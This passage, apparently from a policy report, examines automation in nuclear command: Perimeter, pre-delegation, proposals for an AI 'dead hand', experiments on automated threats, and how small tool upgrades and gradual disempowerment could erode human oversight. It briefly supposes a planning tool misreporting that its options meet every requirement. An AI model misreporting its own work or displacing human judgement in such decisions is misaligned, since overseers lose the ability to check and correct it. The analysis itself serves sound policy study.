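Accounts conflict on the role of humans in the system. Blair wrote that it needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and was otherwise "totally automated". Murray, in *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, summarises a different version from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. In Hoffman's account, Soviet leaders in the early 1980s considered letting a computer alone order retaliation. They eventually fielded a system that left the decision to a few lower-ranking officers deep underground.

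Podvig's evidence supports Hoffman on the main point. Soviet documents show that officials discussed an automatic mode, to be switched on during a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the command system never operated that way. Some of the confusion comes from the names. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command rockets and "Dead Hand" for the automatic arrangement, but most Western writers use the two names interchangeably. RAND, an American research institute, still describes Dead Hand as allowing a launch without oversight by national leaders, and treats a false indication from it as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

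The documents are better evidence about the automatic mode than interviews from 1993, but they do not show how much the officers could decide, which Podvig says is unknown. The officers might have had orders to use their judgement, or a checklist that ended in a launch. Even with full discretion, they would have had little information to judge by, because the conditions for giving them authority included the loss of everyone who could have told them what was happening.

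Sources differ on when Perimeter went on combat duty. West Hawaii Today (2012) gives 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986. The system's present state is also uncertain. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was in place but on lower alert. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that it existed and was still on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, later said that Russia had modernised it, according to a news agency report translated by Russian Defense Policy. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software, but warns that most of what circulates about Perimeter is rumour. None of these statements shows what people in the reserve post would do today.

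### American pre-delegation

Like the Soviet Union, the United States feared losing its leaders. It responded with pre-delegation, giving generals and admirals authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014) explains the difference between the American and Soviet approaches partly by political culture. The Soviet system was so centralised that its leaders would not share launch authority with field commanders, and they relied on bunkers and machinery instead.

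In the mid-1950s, President Eisenhower gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of American territory. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the broader instructions that followed. These allowed commanders to respond with nuclear weapons to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on American forces abroad if they had no time or no means to reach the president. An assault abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks and artillery had overwhelmed American forces in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

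The size of the permitted response depended on which condition was met. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that a commander overseas could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was also under attack. The head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on the Soviet Union if the Soviets had struck the United States and nobody could reach the president. Commanders had to make every effort to consult first, as far as the survival of their forces allowed, and their authority ended once they could reach the president again. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also instructed the Atlantic commander to warn bomber crews and other manned forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

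Eisenhower revised the wording himself because he feared that a commander might assume the authority through "accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Even with these precautions, an ordinary fault could meet the lost-contact condition, because communications between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed.

A general has an advantage over a machine here because the instructions permitted a strike without requiring one. A commander who had lost touch with Washington could consider explanations other than an attack. But pre-delegation also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war, and they did not all understand their authority in the same way. According to Blair, President Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters. General Thomas Power, who ran the strategic forces during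 the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same instructions. In 1998, sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, but the White House would not comment, and current arrangements are secret.

American missile bases have also had a small conditional system. In a Minuteman squadron, five crews of two officers control fifty missiles. As Blair described it in 2014, a launch vote from a single crew starts a timer that runs for at least thirty minutes. When it expires, all fifty missiles launch unless another surviving crew has vetoed the vote. The timer exists in case an attack destroys the other four crews, so the lack of a veto counts as their agreement. The crew still needs the unlock code from a launch order, so the timer replaces the other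 crews' agreement but not the president's.

### When a sensor report works as a trigger

Launch on warning still requires a president to give the order after the warning arrives, but the design of the war plan can make a sensor report work almost like a trigger. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces as the Cold War was ending. Official policy assumed that the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but Butler said the planners built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

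According to Blair, planners left the president the right to wait but made waiting look like defeat through the way they assigned targets. They gave the most critical Soviet targets to the vulnerable silo missiles, so a president who waited would lose the ability to hit them.

This is a Cold War account by a critic, and Butler was looking back after retiring. Chambers and colleagues report that later American policy avoided relying on launch on warning. Whether a president today has a real choice therefore depends on secret details of the war plans, such as how many important targets the submarines and bombers could cover if the silo missiles were destroyed.

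Soviet planners reduced the pressure to launch early by requiring less of the forces that survived an attack. Podvig cites a document in which the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, and calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The procedure also let leaders send the preliminary command based on a warning and hold the launch order until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack. Blair says the Soviet Union copied the American policy of launch on warning, whereas Podvig says it had the technical ability but never made this the primary option. One reason was that it had no radars abroad, so even satellites would not have given its leaders more time to decide.

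Russia has since announced the option. Its 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking the country or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

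Fewer people now handle the warning data. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the Soviet warning satellites first planned a visual channel, through which an operator would help to assess the missile situation, and later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator was less well trained and might be affected by emotion. The threat level now rises automatically, though an operator can report on a separate channel that a warning looks wrong and argue for blocking it. If the leaders respond to the automatic warning with a preliminary command, a machine's classification will have led them to arm a system that acts if they die. The leaders still choose whether to give that command, but they give it to keep their options open and may not think of it as a decision about launching.

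### The case for automated retaliation

Most specialists want to keep people in these procedures. The best-known argument against doing so is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), which Air University also published. Both men taught nuclear strategy to American officers. They argue that new weapons are leaving leaders too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy the command system before anyone could use it.

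Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that an attack will bring retaliation. An enemy might risk a surprise attack if it could kill or paralyse the leaders. Lowther and McGiffin therefore suggest that the president choose the responses in advance, and that artificial intelligence detect an attack, select the appropriate response from the approved list and direct it. They acknowledge that this would go further than Perimeter, because the software would select the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

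They consider three alternatives and find faults in each. The country could build forces that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but that would mean accepting many American deaths before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, which they call contrary to American values. Or it could station its own fast weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control, which would fail if one of them refused. They concede that AI has failed often and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way a program learns the board game Go. They say their main concern, whichever remedy the country chooses, is that current plans do not account for the shrinking time to respond.

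Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped to perfect Perimeter, and a colleague named Zheleznyakov gave Thompson another reason for guaranteeing retaliation. They said the system's purpose was to restrain their own side, according to extracts published by WarfareSims. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This purpose would also explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret, which would make no sense if it were meant to frighten an enemy.

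The Soviet designers argued that their system gave a chance to wait before responding. This argument is strong for a system that waits for nuclear explosions. It gives little support to the American proposal, which would remove that chance by starting the response when an attack was detected, before any warhead had arrived.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputes the claim that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. O'Brien says Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long path, so it gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. He accepts that cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little notice, but says this has been true for decades. Submarines on patrol would survive any of these attacks and could retaliate.

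An automatic response would add little to the deterrence those submarines provide against an attacker who judges the odds well. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if no retaliation comes and loses *L* if it does. The attack is a bad bet whenever the chance of retaliation is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times the gain, any chance above 1% is enough, so going from a 90% chance to near certainty would hardly change the calculation. It would matter for an attacker who believed that killing the president would leave the submarines without orders.

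O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to address that danger. The United States could add mobile command posts and backup communications, restore mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, or give submarine captains a sealed letter with instructions for use if the government is destroyed. The letter is also a response set in advance, but a captain would have to open it, believe that its conditions had been met and carry out its instructions.

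His strongest objection is that an automatic command system would have to recognise an attack from missing and misleading data, whereas a Go program always has the exact position of every piece. Before a war, an enemy would try to feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting began, many of the sensors and networks would be damaged. If designers made the system tolerant enough to ignore such gaps, it might fail to respond to the surprise attack it was built for.

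In a more recent reply in the journal *Survival*, Nathan Orlando of Benedictine College argues that human doubt and fear help keep deterrence stable and that AI should not make launch decisions, according to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. But he also thinks attackers who suspect an automatic response will be less likely to strike. If suspicion is enough to deter them, a state could gain some of the benefit without building an automatic system, though its rivals might respond by building real ones.

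### Testing whether automated threats are more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested a more aggressive use of automation, in which a state threatens to use nuclear weapons first to keep what it has conquered. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out could be suicidal. In theory, handing the launch to a machine might force the other side to back down, just as a driver racing towards another car can force the other driver to swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

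They ran three experiments in the United Kingdom, with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. All the participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend the country. In the others, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries if NATO did so. In some of these he kept control of the launch, and in the rest he announced that AI would launch automatically when Russia's warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the threat was real.

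In the first experiment, making the threat explicit led more people to think Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning (56%, up from 35%). Support for defending Estonia with missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. People put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin controlled it, and the risk of a mistaken launch about 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing his red line when the launch was automatic (20%, compared with 10.9%).

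The text in the first experiment stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. When the second experiment left out that sentence, automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant. The members of parliament, who read the milder wording, reacted less.

| Members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automatic launch |
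|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the red line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change these politicians' estimates of the chance of nuclear use or of a mistake, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automatic system would give them a better excuse for backing down.

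The results give a government some reason to be tempted, but that reason is weak among the people who might make the decision, who matter most. A real opponent would also face the serious practical difficulty of convincing its enemies that it had switched the system on, whereas in the scenario the participants' own intelligence agencies told them so. The scenario did not specify whether Putin could switch the system off again, which a real enemy would also want to know. The experiments concerned a threat of first use, so they do not test whether automated retaliation would deter a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not an argument for building such systems.

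### Automatic steps short of a launch

A state could automate many of the actions that come before a launch, and doing so would attract less opposition than building a doomsday machine. Some of these actions are already partly automated, though people usually start them.

| Step | What starts it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the threat level in Russia's warning system | Software | Described by Ryabikhin |
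| Starting bomber engines and sending up command aircraft | Officers responding to a warning | Documented in the 1979 and 1980 false alarms |
| Switching American silo missiles from ocean to wartime targets | A crew enters a war plan number | Described by Blair |
| Sending Russian orders straight to launchers, and new targets to missiles in flight | An order from commanders | Planned, according to Ryabikhin; current use unconfirmed |
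| Dispersing mobile missiles or submarines when the threat level rises | Software | Hypothetical |
| Reassigning targets as missiles are lost or bases destroyed | Software | Hypothetical |

The human act that remains in retargeting can be very small. Each Minuteman missile stores several targets in its memory, and a crew member types in one number to select a stored target for every missile. Software that chose the number from damage reports would save very little work, but it would take over a judgement about what to destroy.

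The case for automatic dispersal is stronger, because moving missiles out of their garrisons is reversible and makes them harder to destroy, which gives a leader more time to wait. The danger is that the enemy can see them move. Suppose two states each have software that disperses missiles when it detects signs that the other side is preparing to attack, and each program counts dispersal as one of those signs. A false alarm in one state would disperse its missiles, the other state's software would respond by dispersing its own, and that response would seem to confirm the original alarm.

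Schwartz and Horowitz mention a financial precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading caused the stock market to lose about a trillion dollars in value within minutes before prices recovered. Missiles take hours to move, so officers would have far more time to notice a mistake than the traders had. But to correct it, they would have to order their own missiles back to base while the enemy's were still dispersing.

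## How small steps add up without a decision to hand over control

Soviet leaders could turn down a fully automatic Perimeter because they faced an explicit choice about whether to hand control to a machine. An upgrade to a display or a database rarely presents that choice. The official reviewing it compares it with the current system, finds it a little faster or clearer, and approves it. The next official compares the next upgrade with that improved system. Unless someone makes a point of it, nobody compares the latest version with the one from ten years earlier.

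As people's idea of what is normal shifts, a promise to keep a human in the loop can stay true but mean less. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the human in the loop of nuclear command has historically had to "verify and analyze the information" from the warning and communications systems, deal with technical faults, and decide whether to launch. If software takes over the verifying and then the analysing, a human still makes the launch decision, and officials can still accurately say that a human is in the loop.

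### One briefing tool, five upgrades

Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT who used to work for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes how this might happen to the president's briefing material. His essay appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The material for urgent nuclear decisions is now in a paper binder called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book. Long asks whether a decision would change if the same pages appeared on a tablet. He then imagines adding links to databases, information the president seems to want but hasn't asked for, and finally recommended courses of action. He thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk.

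The example below follows his steps and adds software that reassigns weapons during an attack, another use of AI from the same essay. The reasons for approval and the effects on staff are invented.

| Upgrade | Why officials approve it | What the president can still change | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The binder's pages move to a tablet | They are quicker to search | Everything, as before | Very little, while an aide still carries the binder |
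| 2. The tablet draws on live databases | Answers arrive in seconds | Any option, and any fact the president thinks to question | Hearing the doubts of the officer who used to find the answer |
| 3. The tablet selects what the president seems to need | There is less to read in a crisis | Any option, and the president can ask for more information | Noticing what the tablet has left out |
| 4. The tablet recommends options, with arguments for and against | A ranked list is ready in two minutes | Which option to choose, or whether to refuse them all | Getting a plan that the software did not write |
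| 5. Once the president approves an option, software reassigns targets as missiles fail | Fewer targets go uncovered | Whether to approve the attack, and within what limits | Reviewing any particular change of target |

The second upgrade could leave a president without warnings about the quality of the information, though it looks minor because a president can already ask for any information. An officer who looks up the state of a Russian base might mention that the report is two days old or that the analysts disagreed about it. A database will include those details only if its designers thought to add them.

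Suppose that after the fourth upgrade, Strategic Command cuts a planning team from twenty officers to five, who check the software's plans instead of writing their own. The president can still reject every option on the list. But if the president asks for a different one, the team gets it from the same software, because five officers can't write a new plan as quickly as twenty could.

The fifth upgrade is a form of conditional automation. In Long's example, a missile fails at launch, and the software finds another that could hit the same target and works out whether using it would leave a different target uncovered. He places the power to redesign an attack like this at the risky end of the range, even if the software needs the same presidential authorisation as a human operator. The president has authorised an attack whose details may change after the order goes out.

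A careful reviewer could approve all five upgrades, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the staff around the original binder would catch 90% of serious errors before the president acted on them, and each upgrade removes a tenth of the remaining chance of catching an error. A review board that rejects only upgrades removing more than a tenth would approve every one, and the chance would fall to 81%, 73%, 66%, 59% and finally 53%. In general, if the chance starts at *p* and each of *n* upgrades removes a fraction *c* of what is left, the final chance is *p*(1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the board had applied the same rule but compared each version with the original binder, it would have rejected the second upgrade, because the first two together remove 19% of the original chance.

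### Tools that take on new jobs

The example follows one tool with one purpose, but influence can also shift through function creep, in which people gradually start using a tool for jobs its developers did not intend. Many of the tools that could reach nuclear command this way come from conventional war, where armed forces have strong reasons to buy them.

Satellite imagery is a real example. Long reports that the US agency that processes satellite images relies on machine learning for much of the first sorting. Much American targeting, both nuclear and conventional, is based on these images, and he says targeting "already has an element of AI embedded in it". The agency uses machine learning because there are too many pictures for people to handle, a reason that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons in particular.

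Long doesn't think this has caused any harm. He suggests it may even prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when American planners targeted the wrong building. The case shows that AI can enter nuclear planning without anyone deciding that it should, but it is not evidence that the result is dangerous.

A larger route is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Pentagon has since added "Combined" to the name to include allies. Hays describes it as a conventional programme whose core tools, such as automated threat detection, are directly relevant to nuclear forces. The link is also official policy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that integrating nuclear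 command, control and communications is the fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort. Connecting the two networks makes it easier for a conventional tool's output to reach people with nuclear responsibilities, which is the indirect route that worries Shanahan. It does not mean that AI will make nuclear recommendations.

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes. Its summary lists "firebreaks" as a policy option. These would prevent a support tool from moving into a more sensitive role without new review, testing and authorisation. In the five-upgrade example, a firebreak before the fourth step would have forced someone to ask whether the president should receive machine recommendations at all. It would have been less useful at the third step, because software that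 selects information still looks like a support tool.

It is also unclear who would notice a tool crossing such a line. Strategic Command formally leads the American NC3 enterprise, but Hays finds too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. An office that buys a targeting tool for the Air Force has no particular reason to trace where the tool's output goes.

### Why going back gets harder

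The Pentagon could in principle undo any of the five upgrades, but this gets harder as people come to rely on the tool and the alternative disappears. After the first upgrade, an aide can still open the binder. By the fourth, going back means finding and training fifteen planners, and the officers who could have taught them may have retired. The staffing gap could become much larger. Twenty people using the Maven system reportedly did the work of more than 2,000, so an army that stopped using it would have to find at least 1,980 more people or accept getting far less done.

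Keeping the old procedures alongside the software also costs money, because a commander has to pay for both the software and the people who can work without it. If the software works well for several years, paying those people seems wasteful, and the case for keeping them depends on a failure that hasn't happened. Cutting their jobs saves money immediately, while the loss becomes apparent only when the software fails or someone wants to check its work.

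Checking also takes up some of the time the software saves. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), written for the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that commanders in a hurry will be tempted to skip continued evaluation. It adds that as systems become more autonomous, influence moves to the people who design, program and authorise them. If commanders judge the results using data from the same software, they may mistake its consistency for accuracy. For example, a planning tool that evaluates its own options could report for years that they meet every requirement, even if they do not.

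### The pressure to keep adding

Nuclear command would have to change even if nobody wanted AI in it. Engineers are only now replacing many of its analogue components with digital equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the cost of running and modernising all American nuclear forces will approach $1 trillion over the next decade, and some proposals would bring commercial systems into nuclear communications. Digital equipment does not require machine learning, but it makes machine learning easier to add, because a digital database can supply data to whatever program someone adds later, while a language model is hard to connect to a binder or an analogue circuit.

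The Pentagon's general policy on AI favours speed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the whole Department of War (now a secondary name for the Department of Defense) to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) instructs staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system may not do what its users intend. It calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

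Several of these orders bear on the shifting baseline. The Department of War will decide what to fund and what to drop mainly by how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions. Officers who often do the work without a tool would lower its usage figures, even if they were right not to use it. Officials will review the funding of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, and these could include exercises in which staff practise working without it. The memorandum also calls on staff to redesign existing procedures as if today's AI had existed when their predecessors wrote them, rather than just add AI to them. This could remove the older method that a later reviewer would need for comparison.

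The unclassified text neither mentions nuclear weapons nor exempts nuclear forces, so it is evidence of pressure on the whole department rather than of a plan for nuclear command. Its orders to the combatant commands, such as appointing someone to lead AI integration within 30 days, also apply to Strategic Command. Classified annexes may say more. Nuclear forces also have their own safety rules, and the board cannot waive those that Congress has written into law.

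A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic shows how a nuclear emergency can be used to argue for broader permission to use AI. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted military use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them "for any lawful purpose". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that such systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

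According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official said that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile launched at the United States. By this account, Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call the company, which annoyed Michael. The Inquirer puts the exchange at a January meeting, while Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates a similar exchange about hypersonic missiles to early December. According to The Republic, Michael himself linked the dispute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system.

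These reports concern shooting missiles down, and none describes a request to use Claude in a launch decision. However, missile defence and nuclear command use the same warning data and both face short deadlines. Few people would object to a machine's help in the missile-defence scenario, but the permission the Pentagon wanted would have covered every lawful use, including tools that help plan nuclear strikes.

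### Fear of a rival's lead

The January memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Peter W. Singer, who writes on military technology and doubts that AI will start a nuclear war, explains in AI Frontiers why this race may feel more urgent than earlier ones. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, or 59% as many, and the British still could not ignore its fleet. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700, or about 16% as many. Singer argues that leaders see falling behind in AI as total defeat, so they would not tolerate having only 59% of a rival's capability, let alone 16%.

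They also have no reliable way to find out how far behind they are. Fujimoto and Benz recall that a treaty once banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and arms inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement exists for software, so a state that holds back cannot prove it, and its rivals have reason to assume that it is not holding back.

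China has a particular reason to fear missing a real attack because it has far fewer warheads than the United States, and would have less left to retaliate with if a first strike caught its forces unprepared. Shanahan warns that AI which reliably tracked mobile launchers or submarines could make any state doubt its ability to retaliate. A Chinese planner with that worry might accept more false alarms in exchange for earlier warning, and would welcome software designed to provide it. This is an inference from the size of China's arsenal, and it supports investing in warning rather than automatic launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 public requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI-related projects, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions, though the most secret work might not appear in such requests.

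### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states through the same process, without any sudden takeover by machines and without any machine seeking power.

They start by claiming that large institutions now serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these institutions explicitly, through choices such as how to vote and what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions need human labour and thought to function. If machines do that work instead, the implicit influence disappears and the explicit influence weakens. The institutions may then pursue goals that people never wanted, and AI may pursue those goals more effectively than people did. A loss of influence in one area also spreads to others, as when companies that no longer need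 workers use their wealth to shape the law. In the end, people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes at all.

This theory adds a distinction between explicit and implicit influence to the nuclear case. A president's right to refuse an attack is explicit. Nuclear command also depends on the implicit influence of hundreds of people who watch sensors, write plans and answer telephones. Any of them may notice that something is wrong, as officers at several command posts did in November 1979. Much of this protection exists only because people are needed to do the work, so it can disappear when software does the work better, even if every formal check remains.

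Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. If the Air Force expects software to write attack plans in five years, it has little reason to train young planners today, so human skill can decline before the software arrives. If the software then performs poorly, commanders may use it anyway because there are too few trained planners to replace it.

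In other respects the theory fits nuclear command poorly. It relies mainly on competition, in which companies that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't. Companies find out every day whether they are losing. Nuclear forces have not fought each other, so a state that keeps its human planners suffers no visible defeat. The pressure on nuclear command is more likely to come through budgets, staff cuts and tools that conventional forces have already adopted. Fujimoto and Benz, who apply the theory to military AI, think commanders will find machines faster and perhaps cheaper than people, and may come to think it irresponsible not to use them. They add that people might not notice the loss of control until after it had happened.

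*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the theory, observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The nuclear version can happen with less progress. The first three upgrades to the briefing tool need little beyond existing software, and an unreliable tool could still displace planners if officials expected it to improve. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment across society. Nuclear command should be easier to protect, because a small number of officials control what enters it and could refuse new tools.

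### The sceptics' case

Many specialists think this argument underestimates the obstacles. Singer makes the fullest case in AI Frontiers, based largely on what armed forces need. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Many could move or hide, and analysts had to check whether each strike had worked. AI helps with this kind of work. Nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets that planners chose long ago, so Singer sees little for AI to speed up. This is persuasive for cities, silos and airfields, but less so for mobile missile launchers, which are the kind of target AI is good at finding.

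He also doubts that leaders would ever share the decision with a machine. He argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to defer to one even over a Supreme Court nomination. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, so a president who proposed to rely on it for nuclear war could expect a public outcry. Authoritarian rulers guard their authority even more closely. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, holds the power to order a launch.

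The technology is another obstacle. Like the critics of an American "dead hand", Singer points to enemy deception and the lack of any past nuclear war to learn from. The command system is three generations old and cost many billions of dollars. Singer expects an elected leader who even considered rebuilding it around AI would risk their career.

The people who run this system are cautious by training. Hays describes a rule that two people must act together, secret information divided so that nobody knows enough to act alone, and electronic locks on weapons designed to slow the process. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense (2019) that nuclear command was "the ultimate human decision" and that "we have to be very careful". Civilian writers are wary too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports a search that found several hundred works published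 since 2022, most of them negative about using AI in nuclear weapons systems. Because a chatbot ran the search, it is only a rough guide to opinion.

The sceptics' best evidence is historical. Computers began processing radar data for American air defence in the 1950s. Early-warning radars then filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s satellite systems were using software to recognise the heat of a missile. Presidents still decide whether to use nuclear weapons some seventy years after the first of these steps, though someone could have predicted at each stage that machines would soon be in charge. Singer quotes a study that found nuclear command has long combined "automation but not autonomy".

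Current evidence supports the same conclusion. Shanahan found no sign that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp judged in 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were becoming a lower priority, and told War on the Rocks (2026) that there had been modest progress towards agreement on human control. They said some work continues, such as using AI to protect nuclear command from cyberattack.

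Another objection is that the comparison with today's system overstates how much influence the president has now, with only a few minutes and a paper binder. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool might let the president weigh the military effects and civilian deaths of several options far more carefully than is possible now. Human advisers might still do better if they had days to work, but they would not have that long during a missile attack.

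This objection also applies to the earlier arithmetic, which counted only the share of errors that people catch and not how many the software makes. After five upgrades, staff miss 47% of serious errors instead of 10%, so the software must make almost four-fifths fewer of them to keep the president from acting on more than before. If errors fall further than that, the system is safer even though people have less influence over it.

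### What the two sides actually dispute

Neither side expects a nuclear-armed government to announce soon that a machine will decide when to launch. Both sides agree that AI outside nuclear command can mislead the people inside it. Singer himself warns that deception, faulty data and overconfidence could bring leaders closer to war.

People disagree about whether advice amounts to influence. Singer's argument about proud, distrustful leaders is a strong reason to doubt that they would hand over the final choice, but machine advice can still reach a president through officers and analysts. In a reply published with Singer's article in AI Frontiers, a reader asks whether a leader would decline to consult the best-informed adviser in history.

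Sceptics also point to seventy years of automation that left the president in charge. Those who worry about small steps reply that formal authority survived, but that the record is little evidence of effective influence, which nobody was tracking. Hays adds that today's AI is "of an entirely different order of speed and scope" from earlier automation. The old hardware is a weak guarantee for the future because the United States is replacing it. Shanahan himself thinks that, on the current trajectory, AI is likely to enter NC3 systems over the next decade.

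Singer and Long also disagree about authoritarian states. Singer thinks that a ruler who shares power with nobody will not give any to a machine. Long reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about retaliation. A ruler who trusts neither his generals nor any successor might prefer a program that acts only after his death, because it takes no power from him while he lives. Perimeter only partly supports Long's view, because Soviet leaders kept officers in the bunker.

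The hardest disagreement to settle is whether better software would make up for weaker human checking. In the invented example, the answer depends on whether serious errors fall by four-fifths. For a real nuclear command system, there are no public figures for how many errors the software would make or what share of errors the staff now catch.

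## How human influence on nuclear decisions can be measured

The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American metrics for judging where AI should be used in nuclear command, control and communications, and no agreed guidance for comparing AI with simpler equipment or changes in doctrine that might do the same job. Secret metrics may exist, but RAND found a similar gap in 2016, when the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

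Effective influence is hard to measure because official records rarely show what the forces would have done if a commander had judged differently. A reviewer needs to know this to tell whether the commander's judgement mattered.

### What a signature proves

The easiest evidence to collect is a log of who approved each machine recommendation and when, but such a log can show little more than that nobody skipped the formal step. If software makes 100 recommendations and one is wrong, an officer who checks each one carefully approves 99, while an officer who checks nothing approves all 100. But a careful officer would also approve all 100 if the software made no mistakes, so an auditor who finds 100 approvals can't tell whether the officer checked them.

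Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call this kind of approval a "procedural façade of control". They argue that a person in the loop is there to catch the machine's failures, and can't do that without enough time and knowledge. An organisation can also reward the wrong thing. They cite an unnamed source in the Israeli military who said that commanders judged officers by how many targets they generated. If that is true, commanders would have seen a rising number of approvals as good work.

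Counting rejections is not much better, because an officer who rejected advice at random would seem very independent. Amoroso and colleagues also mention research on "selective adherence", in which people accept a machine's advice when it fits what they already believe. An officer who did this would approve some recommendations and reject others, so the log would look like a record of careful judgement.

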